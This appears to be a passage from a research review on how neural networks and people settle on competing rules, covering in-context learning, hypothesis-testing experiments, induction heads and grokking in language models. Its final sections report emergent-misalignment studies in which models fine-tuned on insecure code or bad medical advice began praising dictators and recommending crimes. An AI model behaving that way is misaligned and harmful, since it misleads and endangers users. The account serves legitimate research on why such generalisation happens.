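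The training data contained 12,800 kinds of handwritten character, each with 20 images and a fixed label. A prompt showed two labelled images and then a third image to label, which was always the same kind of character as one of the first two. The network could copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training. To tell which it did, the researchers tested it on prompts with swapped labels. For example, if character X always had label 24 in training and character Y had label 25, the test prompt labelled X as 25 and Y as 24, then showed another X to label. An answer of 25 would come from the prompt, and an answer of 24 from training.

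Early in training, the networks mostly copied the label from the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, they showed both this strategy and recall of the label from training. After that, they almost always gave the label from training, but when that label was missing from the prompt, they did hardly better than chance. The network recalls which label belongs to the character, finds that label in the prompt and copies it, a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

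The two strategies share the second of the network's two layers, where attention heads find a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, heads initially attend to the previous item, which links each label to the image before it, but later each position attends mainly to itself. To check this, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run. After an initial period of training, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the final one barely changed the network's behaviour. The strategy also stayed the same when they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones.

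Sharing parts can also help a strategy form. Networks that could use either strategy had quickly learned to copy from the prompt. When the researchers trained networks on data with new labels in every prompt, so that only copying would work, the networks learned very slowly. They learned quickly when the researchers supplied a fixed second layer from the end of an ordinary training run.

That layer had supported in-context learning earlier in its run, so this experiment could not show that the hybrid strategy alone was responsible. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Second layers taken from this run after about 10 to 32 million sequences enabled in-context learning, but those from much earlier or later did not. However, networks that had already fully developed the hybrid strategy never developed in-context learning, even after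 a return to data that allowed both. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *strategy coopetition*.

They also built a small mathematical model with four lists of adjustable numbers, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. In-context learning needs **a**, **b** and **c**, while the hybrid strategy needs **d**, **b** and **c**. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors of the two strategies, gradient descent minimises

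(*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + *c*₀ |**a**|² |**d**|²

The last term, with strength *c*₀, penalises having both **a** and **d**. Because the constant μ is positive, only the hybrid strategy can bring the total loss to zero. The researchers made **d** longer than **a**, so **d** took longer to learn. In simulations, **a** formed first and then faded as **d** grew.

If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it could do the task as well as the hybrid strategy, so the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one in the question. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers, although those runs were too short for it to fade fully even on the original data. This intervention supports the model better than the similar curves do.

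In-context learning and the hybrid strategy are hard to describe as two finished hypotheses, because they share most of their parts. The network develops in-context learning partly because components that are useful for the hybrid strategy are also useful for in-context learning.

### Two circuits or one unfinished solution

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy found distinct circuits in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous one. Each task used a different table of these probabilities. Some transformers generalised using a circuit called an induction head, which found earlier appearances of the current symbol in the prompt and checked what came next. Others averaged information from all neighbouring pairs of symbols into one internal list of numbers,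 the *task vector*, which identified the table from training. Simpler versions of both strategies counted single symbols instead of pairs.

With about 94 tasks, transformers that differed only in their random seed either developed the generalising circuit early or did not develop it at all within 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of part of this circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of tasks needed for generalisation. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each task raised the number about tenfold. Whichever circuit becomes useful first therefore has an advantage. The researchers also estimate that transformers of this size would never switch to memorisation with more than about 7,000 tasks, probably because they could not convert that many task vectors into the right probabilities.

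A formula based only on loss and complexity does not fully explain these results. Slowing a circuit's learning does not change either predictor's loss or program length. Refitting α, β and γ might account for the effect of this slowing, but the formula would still give a single *p* for each number of tasks and steps. When seeds divide into two groups, it can at best describe their average.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain transient generalisation without competing circuits. They analysed the regression task using kernel methods, which cannot learn new features. With more data, these methods learn increasingly complex parts of the memorising solution. They first learn the average of the training tasks, then a term that combines the inputs and outputs in the prompt, which gives approximately the generalising solution. More complex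 terms then move the predictions towards the nearest training task. On this account, the generalising solution is an underfitted memorising solution, so learning does not involve a choice between the two.

The theory predicts that memorisation depends on finer statistics of the training tasks than their average and spread. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks with the same average and spread. The sets differed mainly in their *kurtosis*, a measure of how common extreme values are. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation, and transformers trained on tasks with no excess kurtosis kept generalising throughout the run. In another experiment, a simpler network with fixed random features generalised from only four carefully spaced tasks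 and had not begun to memorise them after a billion examples.

These experiments show that the number of tasks alone doesn't predict what a network learns. They don't rule out separate circuits in transformers, since a transformer could form them from the same statistics. The mathematical theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Still, a learner without competing circuits can first generalise and then memorise, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that two candidates were competing.

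### Does a good fit mean that the network represents a posterior?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context generalisation is Bayesian depends on what one assumes about the learner. Some researchers had called it non-Bayesian because the memorising predictor is the best one for the training tasks. But the generalising predictor is optimal for the true distribution of tasks, and a learner that prefers simplicity may be right to choose it. Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously conclude that the transformers are approximately Bayesian if one allows for a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data. Their account is a *rational analysis*, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a situation under certain constraints. They say it does not explain how a transformer weighs the strategies internally.

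The formula's accuracy depends a good deal on the constraints. Without α, it predicts that networks memorise far earlier than they do, and without β it penalises complexity too heavily. An ideal Bayesian learner with the simplest version of the prior therefore describes these transformers poorly. The success of the adjusted formula is good evidence that loss and complexity affect the outcome, but much weaker evidence that training calculates a posterior. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly accepts that small transformers can closely match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but argues that this does not make gradient training a form of Bayesian updating over the weights.

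There is better evidence of a posterior inside the network for the other process, weighing tasks against a prompt. Gibson and colleagues' tests with simple linear decoders suggested that their task vectors contained the probabilities of the training tasks, and not the counts of symbol pairs from which a network could calculate them. When the researchers replaced one task's vector with another's, the transformer made the second task's predictions, so the vector also affected the output. However, this posterior covers only memorised tasks, and the experiment did not find an internal quantity corresponding to *p*, the weight between memorising and generalising.

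### Tests on larger models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar formula to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models answered yes or no to questions about whether they would make certain statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers, all consistent with one personality. As the number of examples *N* grew, the probability that a model continued in that personality followed an S-shaped curve. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, a method called *activation steering*, moved the curve sideways. The researchers described both effects with

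log odds of the personality = *b* + *am* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *m* is the strength of the steering. They interpret *b* as the model's prior, which steering changes, and the last term as evidence from the prompt. With four fitted parameters, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the fit had not used.

Here *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, not the number of training steps, so the result concerns how a trained model uses evidence. Each new example has less weight than the previous one, whereas a Bayesian learner with only these two hypotheses would give equal weight to independent, equally informative examples. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses, so the models, like the people solving the block puzzle, may match a posterior only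 on average.

*Stories in Space* (2026) looks for changing beliefs in language models as they read stories. It finds that the models' behaviour and internal activity follow smooth paths through spaces with a few dimensions, and that the two spaces share some structure. This is consistent with a model keeping track of what it has read, but smooth paths do not establish that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

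More direct tests ask models to state their probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on a game of twenty questions and on invented worlds where they identified fictional proteins from experimental results. The researchers could calculate or closely approximate the correct posterior there after each result. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated posteriors exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

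Earlier studies reviewed by Filbry and colleagues found that language models weight evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt. A Bayesian learner would treat "red, red, blue" and "blue, red, red" alike if the balls came from the same urn. In one of these studies, models were Bayesian only when their answers were averaged over different orders. Reasoning models can avoid this problem by writing out the calculation. They then test hypotheses in a fairly literal sense, with explicit candidates and probabilities. Their success does not show that a model performs the same calculation internally when it answers immediately.

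## Comparisons of networks with people learning the same rules

People can also write out their hypotheses, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether learning usually involves testing any. Krechevsky (1932) argued in *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning* that rats' early choices in a learning task only look random. A rat may try one approach, such as always going left, and give it up for another when it fails, until it finds the correct one. In *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"*, Krechevsky (1933) used the word "hypothesis" for any systematic way of responding before the animal solves the problem. This definition refers only to behaviour, so a network that follows a simple rule before learning a better one would also have hypotheses.

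Kenneth Spence defended the opposing view, that rewards gradually strengthen the tendency to approach a cue. In an invented example, food is always behind a white door and never behind a black one, and the doors swap sides at random. A rat starts with a preference for the left side worth 50 units, and each trial adds one unit to white's advantage over black. The rat goes left every time, finding food half the time, until white's advantage exceeds 50. After that it always chooses white. Its accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%, although white's advantage grew at a constant rate. Spence (1938), in *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees*, therefore denied that sudden jumps in learning curves were evidence against gradual association.

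Both theories could explain a sudden jump, so Spence devised another test, which swapped the rewarded and unrewarded cues before the animal showed any sign of learning. The swap should slow learning if the animal had been building up a preference for the original cue, but make no difference if it had only been testing irrelevant hypotheses such as "go left". Amsel (1995), a former student of Spence's, reports in the memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* that the swap did slow learning, and treats this as proof of the gradual account.

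### Learning curves in people

The dispute continued in the 1960s with studies of people sorting patterns into categories. In *Component learning*, Trabasso and Bower describe a theory in which people try out features such as colour to see whether they determine the category, and solve the problem suddenly when they start attending to the right one. They cite as evidence learning curves that stayed flat at 50% until people solved the problem.

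Averaging can hide such jumps, as *Mathematical concept formation in children* explains. If four people jump from 50% to 100% accuracy after trials 5, 10, 15 and 20, their average rises in steps through 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%, though nobody learned gradually. Researchers can reveal the jumps by lining up the curves at each person's last error and looking at the trials before it. *A fundamental property of all-or-none models* applied tests of this kind to seven experiments with children, adults and rats. The results mostly supported sudden learning, but some curves were not flat before the last error.

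Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, then tried something close to Spence's test on people and changed the relevant feature several times during learning. Their simplest theory predicted no effect, because it assumed that people pick hypotheses at random and ignore past evidence. But the changes slowed learning. They kept the idea of hypothesis testing but proposed that people rule out features that conflict with the evidence, then forget after a while that they have done so. A hypothesis tester with a memory would therefore also show the effect that Spence attributed to gradual association.

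*Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) credits a 1966 study by Levine with leading researchers to reject the assumption of no memory. Levine included trials without feedback, in which a person's answers can reveal their current hypothesis but the person gets no new evidence about it. Tests on ambiguous bracket strings work similarly for networks.

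### Sudden switches without a search

If Spence was right, gradual learning should be able to produce the sudden changes that people experience as insight. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 99 people and 99 very small networks. The people watched clouds of moving dots and pressed one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion determined the correct key. Later, without warning, the dots' colour began to predict it too, which was most useful when the motion was hard to see.

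The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if it was steeper than any in a control group, for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, and 39 of those 49 said afterwards that they had used colour.

Each network had one input for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight *w* and a second adjustable number, a gate *g*, and chose a key according to whether the total was positive or negative:

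total = *g*₁*w*₁ × motion + *g*₂*w*₂ × colour

Training used gradient descent with random noise in every update and a penalty on the absolute size of the gates. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty pulls small gates towards zero as strongly as large ones. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched suddenly. They did so on average 175 trials after colour became useful, compared with 130 trials for people.

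While colour was still random, the penalty kept the colour gate near zero in all the networks. Noise could still make the colour weight substantial without affecting any answers, which Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge". When colour became useful, its weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

The effect of this difference follows from the update rule. The colour input had a typical size of 0.22 and the penalty a strength of 0.07, so leaving noise aside, the gate grows only if

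0.22 × colour weight × error > 0.07

With an error of 0.5, the left side is 0.132 for a weight of 1.2 and 0.044 for a weight of 0.4, so the gate opens in the first case and stays shut in the second. As the gate opens, the colour weight also grows faster, through the same multiplicative growth that produces stepwise learning in deeper networks.

Two interventions support this explanation. Giving new networks the average weights of those that had switched raised the share of sudden switches to 70.7%. Removing noise from the updates prevented switching entirely, while adding enough noise made every network switch. A sudden switch therefore does not show that a learner tested a hypothesis. The silent weights resemble the hidden strengths that Spence inferred in animals, although the weights came from noise rather than reward.

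The networks resembled people less closely than the totals suggest. Löwe and colleagues gave colour its own input, so the networks never had to discover it as a separate feature. With ordinary weight decay or no penalty, the networks did not reproduce the mix of learners who did and didn't switch, or the wide range of delays. In a larger version with 48 hidden neurons, only 18 of 99 networks switched suddenly. The researchers also paired each small network with a person of similar accuracy on the motion task. The number of small networks that switched matched the number of people who did, but the networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched.

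### A rule and its exceptions

The bug-labelling study by Rubruck and colleagues allows a more detailed comparison, because learners can pass through several recognisable strategies. In the first experiment, 207 people labelled bugs with feedback in five blocks of 48 trials, then took a test without feedback. For some people, a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions to the one-feature rule. For others, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last, or fell from half to zero.

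For each person, the researchers trained one network on the same bugs in the same order. Each network had 32 hidden ReLU neurons and very small starting weights, and gradient descent updated the weights after every trial.

To identify strategies, the researchers compared the answers in each block with ten possibilities: the correct rule with its exceptions, the main rule alone, five other one-feature rules, two strategies that each repeat a single answer, and random responding. They allowed for occasional slips and chose the strategy with the best statistical fit. In an evenly mixed block, only 12 of the 48 trials distinguish the correct strategy from the main rule alone, because the two give the same answer on the rest.

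When exceptions were mixed in evenly, 47.6% of people were following the rule alone by the third block, and 25.4% were using the correct strategy. People who followed the rule alone moved to the correct strategy in the next block 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people using other strategies. This looks like people adopting a hypothesis and then revising it.

The networks learned the rule before the exceptions because three quarters of the examples pushed their weights towards the rule and a quarter pushed against it. Learning the rule made them worse at the exceptions, since they applied it to those bugs too. Their average accuracy on exceptions stayed below 50% until trial 139, with a low of 44% at around trial 70. All 63 networks trained on the evenly mixed order fell below chance on exceptions at some point in the first half of training, and their lowest points averaged 34%.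 Some networks would dip below chance by luck alone, so the long dip in the average is stronger evidence. Accuracy passed 60% after a median of 48 trials on ordinary bugs and 144 on exceptions, though five networks never reached 60% on exceptions.

At the final test, people and networks divided among the two main strategies as follows:

| Exceptions during training | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
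|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixed evenly | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Decreased gradually | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The order of the examples affected people and networks in the same direction. However, the researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, internal noise and a 30% rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy, so some of the similarity comes from the fitting. Introducing exceptions gradually improved people's test accuracy on all bugs, whereas the networks improved on exceptions but got slightly worse at ordinary bugs. This loss disappeared after an extra block of evenly mixed training.

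Learners who succeed at this task end with a rule and a list of exceptions, the combination studied in the Rules-and-Facts model. The classification can show when their answers first fit that combination, but not whether they had considered it earlier.

### From similar curves to similar mechanisms

If a network reproduces people's learning curves, its mechanism is sufficient for that behaviour. Such a result can refute the claim that only a special insight process could cause a sudden switch, but it can't show that people use the network's mechanism, because very different processes can produce the same curve. For example, the rat choosing between two doors would show the same sudden jump if it had been testing hypotheses.

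A more informative test is to change something that should matter if the proposed mechanism is right, and see whether people and networks respond alike. Rubruck and colleagues did this in a second experiment. In their networks, learning the rule had *compressed* the internal representations, so that after 48 trials the eight bugs differed almost entirely along one direction, which corresponded to the rule. To learn the exceptions, a network had to start separating the bugs by the other features again. The researchers proposed that introducing exceptions gradually helps with this, so it should help more when earlier learning has caused more compression.

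The researchers first trained networks on a different set of bugs, using either a one-feature rule or a rule that required comparing two features. The networks' representations had an effective dimension of 1.09 after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after the two-feature rule. Introducing exceptions gradually then raised test accuracy on those exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature rule and 1.8 points after the two-feature rule. When the researchers froze the hidden layer so that it could not compress anything, gradual introduction raised accuracy by about 11 points in both cases. This is good evidence that compression caused the difference in the networks.

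The same experiment with 1,027 people gave a similar pattern. Gradual introduction raised the share of people using the correct strategy in the final block from 41.7% to 78.8% after the one-feature rule, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after the two-feature rule. The networks had kept their settings from the first experiment, apart from the rates of random answers, so this agreement is harder to attribute to fitting.

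The study does not settle the old dispute over whether people learn such rules by testing hypotheses or by gradually adjusting associations. Someone who had just found that a single feature was enough might reasonably try one-feature hypotheses first on the next task. The study also relied on reaction times and did not measure people's internal representations. When exceptions were mixed in evenly, people took no longer over them than over ordinary bugs in the first two blocks, but about 8–11% longer in the last three. That fits a learner who has begun to treat exceptions separately, which either process could produce.

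### Describing answers as a mixture of hypotheses

A learner's answers at a single moment can also be more informative than its accuracy over time. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used such answers in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* to find which readable hypotheses best describe a network trained to predict people's judgements.

One of their tasks was the *number game*, in which people see a few numbers produced by a hidden program and judge which others it is likely to produce. The researchers first trained a transformer with 30 million weights to imitate a Bayesian model that considers 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" and "multiples of 8". They then trained it further on people's answers. On new sets of numbers, the transformer's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

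To interpret the result, they approximated the network's answers with a *sparse mixture*, a weighted combination of a few hypotheses from the Bayesian model:

probability of "yes" ≈ (1 − γ) × (total share of hypotheses that say yes) + γ/2

The shares add up to 1, and γ allows for random answers. A fitting procedure adjusts them to match the network's answers to many questions, with a penalty for spreading the shares over many hypotheses. For the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the three largest shares reported were 0.26 for "multiples of 8", 0.24 for "ending in 8" and 0.17 for "even numbers". Ignoring γ and the smaller shares, these give:

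| Number | Multiples of 8 | Ending in 8 | Even numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89 and ruled out "ending in 8", because 80 doesn't end in 8. People's answers were still partly consistent with "ending in 8", and the network learned to imitate them. Strict elimination of hypotheses therefore describes their behaviour poorly here.

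Training on human answers also shifted the mixtures towards simpler rules. In a task with logical rules such as "the largest blue object in the set", the best-fitting hypotheses used 2.2 fewer operations on average. In a task with eight objects that differed in three features, like the bugs, the share of cases best described by a one-feature rule rose from 2% to 17% after training on younger adults' answers, and to 5% after training on older adults' answers. The Bayesian models already gave more weight to short rules, so people's preference for simplicity seems to be stronger than the one built into those models.

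Lake and colleagues checked the method on the number-game network before training it on human answers, using problems with known rules. The method identified the right mathematical rule in 97.1% of cases but recovered only 1.9% of rules that covered a range of numbers, which is unsurprising because neighbouring ranges are so similar. They couldn't run the same check after training on human answers because nobody knows the correct mixture. The method also uses only hypotheses from the original Bayesian model, so it could describe an unfamiliar strategy as a combination of familiar rules.

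Like an average learning curve, the mixture doesn't show how each person behaved. The network learned from many people's answers, so shares of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.17 could come from people who each used a single rule or from people who were each undecided between several. The shares also don't show that the network contains three separate rules, because the procedure fits only the network's answers and doesn't examine its weights.

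## Evidence from large language models

A large language model learns many rules at once, from text not arranged to separate them. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. Researchers can examine checkpoints saved during pretraining to look for a rule as it forms. Fine-tuning allows experiments closer to those on ambiguous data, because researchers can choose examples that fit several rules and see which one the model adopts.

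### A copying rule that forms early

Induction heads appear in language models as well as in small transformers that learn sequences of symbols. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied them in 34 transformers over the course of training. The circuit applies a simple rule: if the current token has appeared before, predict the token that followed it last time. This takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs":

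1. The first head has copied information from every token to the one after it, so the position of "Dursley" contains a record that "Mrs" came before.
2. The second head searches for a position with a record of "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The second head can't do this alone, because "Dursley" by itself carries no information about the word before it. Ordinary one-layer models therefore never developed the circuit.

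In deeper models of every size, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. Over the same period, the models became better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

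The new copying rule also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there. One would expect this mistake from a model that had started to apply the rule.

To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each position could mix in information about the previous token. This let a single layer form the circuit, which normally requires two. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that ablating a head in a finished model can't provide this kind of evidence, because it shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. In small attention-only models, ablation did remove almost all of the ability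 to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when the circuit forms. If each update uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, the number of updates needed is approximately

574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages per update, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Runs with different seeds also formed the circuit at about the same time, so the seed matters much less here than it does for the frequencies in modular addition.

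When more passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, the induction heads became stronger but did not form earlier. When only 30% of passages contained such pairs, the model had too little evidence for the copying rule, and the heads did not form.

### Changes inside the model across checkpoints

This circuit appears to form less suddenly when measured inside the model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how parts of a small model responded to different patterns in text. The response to repeated patterns grew slowly from around step 2,000 and began to grow rapidly some time before step 10,000.

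*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looked for more general changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It compared checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, using a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes the internal activity of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. This shows which features persist and which belong to one checkpoint. Early features often responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off.

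This only loosely resembles a general rule replacing memorised cases. A detector for one word can be correct and useful, so it isn't necessarily an alternative to a detector for the whole category. With so few checkpoints, it's also hard to tell whether the early features turned into the later ones or faded as others grew.

### Why a single pass hides the contest

In a grokking experiment, researchers compare a network's performance on examples it has seen many times and examples it has never seen. Pretraining rarely allows this comparison. A language model trains on most of its text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise a passage. If its loss is already low on a passage it hasn't reached yet, it must have generalised from other text. Test questions are also rarely entirely new to the model, because its training text usually includes something relevant to them.

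The training loss also averages over many abilities. If a new rule lowers the loss by 2 on one token in every 10,000, the overall loss falls by only 0.0002, too little to see on a graph. A smooth curve could contain thousands of such changes, much like the small steps that Kunin and colleagues describe.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reported that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Two later claims of something similar in pretraining depend heavily on how memorisation is defined.

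Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on mathematics, coding, common sense and chemistry. They paired groups of training passages with similar test questions. In the mathematics groups they describe in detail, test accuracy rose after the loss on the matching passages had settled, and the delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They call this *local grokking* because different groups of data go through it at different times.

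OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and only some of them process a given token. Li, Fan and Zhou recorded the experts used for each passage, layer by layer, and counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into another's. As the model learned the passages, these lists became less alike. After the loss settled, they became more alike again, except in the final layer. The similarity of the lists correlated strongly with test accuracy (an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 in all four areas), but the training loss did not track accuracy consistently.

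The later convergence suggests that the model was still reorganising its computation after the loss on those passages had stopped changing. The label "memorised" is more doubtful because, as the study acknowledges, the loss may settle before the model has read a passage, so the model predicted some of the "memorised" passages by generalising. The correlations also rest on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to correlate.

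Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the change came from pretraining. They therefore tested grammar without fine-tuning, by checking whether models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to the same sentence with "this sketches". They counted an example as exposed if the crucial phrase, in either its correct or its incorrect form, appeared word for word in the training text.

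In runs of 2,000 steps, the 60-million-weight model reached 80% accuracy on exposed examples 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed ones. When the researchers divided the examples at random into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 times for each test and seed, the delay was rarely as large. However, they had selected the five grammatical tests they analysed from 67 over several rounds, and the last round removed a test that showed no delay. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which the random grouping did not control for. The models handled familiar phrases first, but those phrases may have been easier for them even without memorisation.

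The study does confirm that the average loss hides differences between abilities, since it fell smoothly while the grammatical abilities improved at different times. The models' internal representation of each grammatical contrast also used more independent directions after they had generalised, whereas networks that grok modular addition use fewer. If the same kind of process occurs in both cases, it doesn't always change the representations in the same way.

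### Several rules that fit bad advice

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control, because they choose the examples themselves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

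Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and also by training only a tiny set of added weights. It looks less strange if one lists some of the rules that the data fit. Suppose every training example is a request for medical advice with a bad answer:

| Rule | Medical advice | Financial advice | Summary of a medical text | Question about politics |
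|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give bad medical advice | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Give bad advice on any topic | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Mislead people about medicine in any task | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| Behave badly in general | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

All four rules fit the training data, although the people who built the dataset have only the narrow one in mind.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, tested models on inputs like those in the table's other columns. Their data combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts that shared the task, and changing the topic made less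 difference. That fits "bad advice on any topic" better than "mislead people about medicine". But the models also misbehaved somewhat on other tasks, so no single row of the table describes them well.

### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow fine-tuning would have such broad effects. To find out why models generalise this way, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

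Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was surprisingly difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics, which directly contradicts the general rule of giving bad answers on any topic, weakened both that rule and the narrow medical one instead of leaving only the narrow one. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

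What worked was a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The fine-tuned model had to minimise

loss on bad medical advice + *β* × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, and the model is able to represent it.

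With a weaker penalty, the model again seemed to have no general misalignment, but the misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. The model had learned the general solution too weakly to affect its answers, so the behavioural test had missed it.

Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions that they had trained in the same way, without changing the original weights. In the simplest version, fine-tuning learned a single list of numbers to add to the model's internal activity. In two others, it learned small or larger sets of extra weights. The results were similar in each case:

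| Measure | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the bad medical advice | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the added numbers at the lowest loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss after adding noise | Slower | Faster |
| Influence on text from the pretraining distribution | Greater | Smaller |

Noise was added by replacing the learned numbers *x* with √(1 − *ε*²)*x* + *εy*, where *y* was at right angles to *x*. With *ε* = 0.1, 99.5% of *x* remains. The narrow solution lost more of its performance at every noise level.

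When they removed the penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training, the models went back to the general solution. The medical examples alone were therefore not enough to maintain the narrow solution. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produced a narrowly misaligned one.

The smaller size of the general solution recalls the efficiency account of grokking, in which weight decay favours solutions that need smaller weights. But here the general solution also fits the training examples better, so the loss alone is a reason to prefer it.

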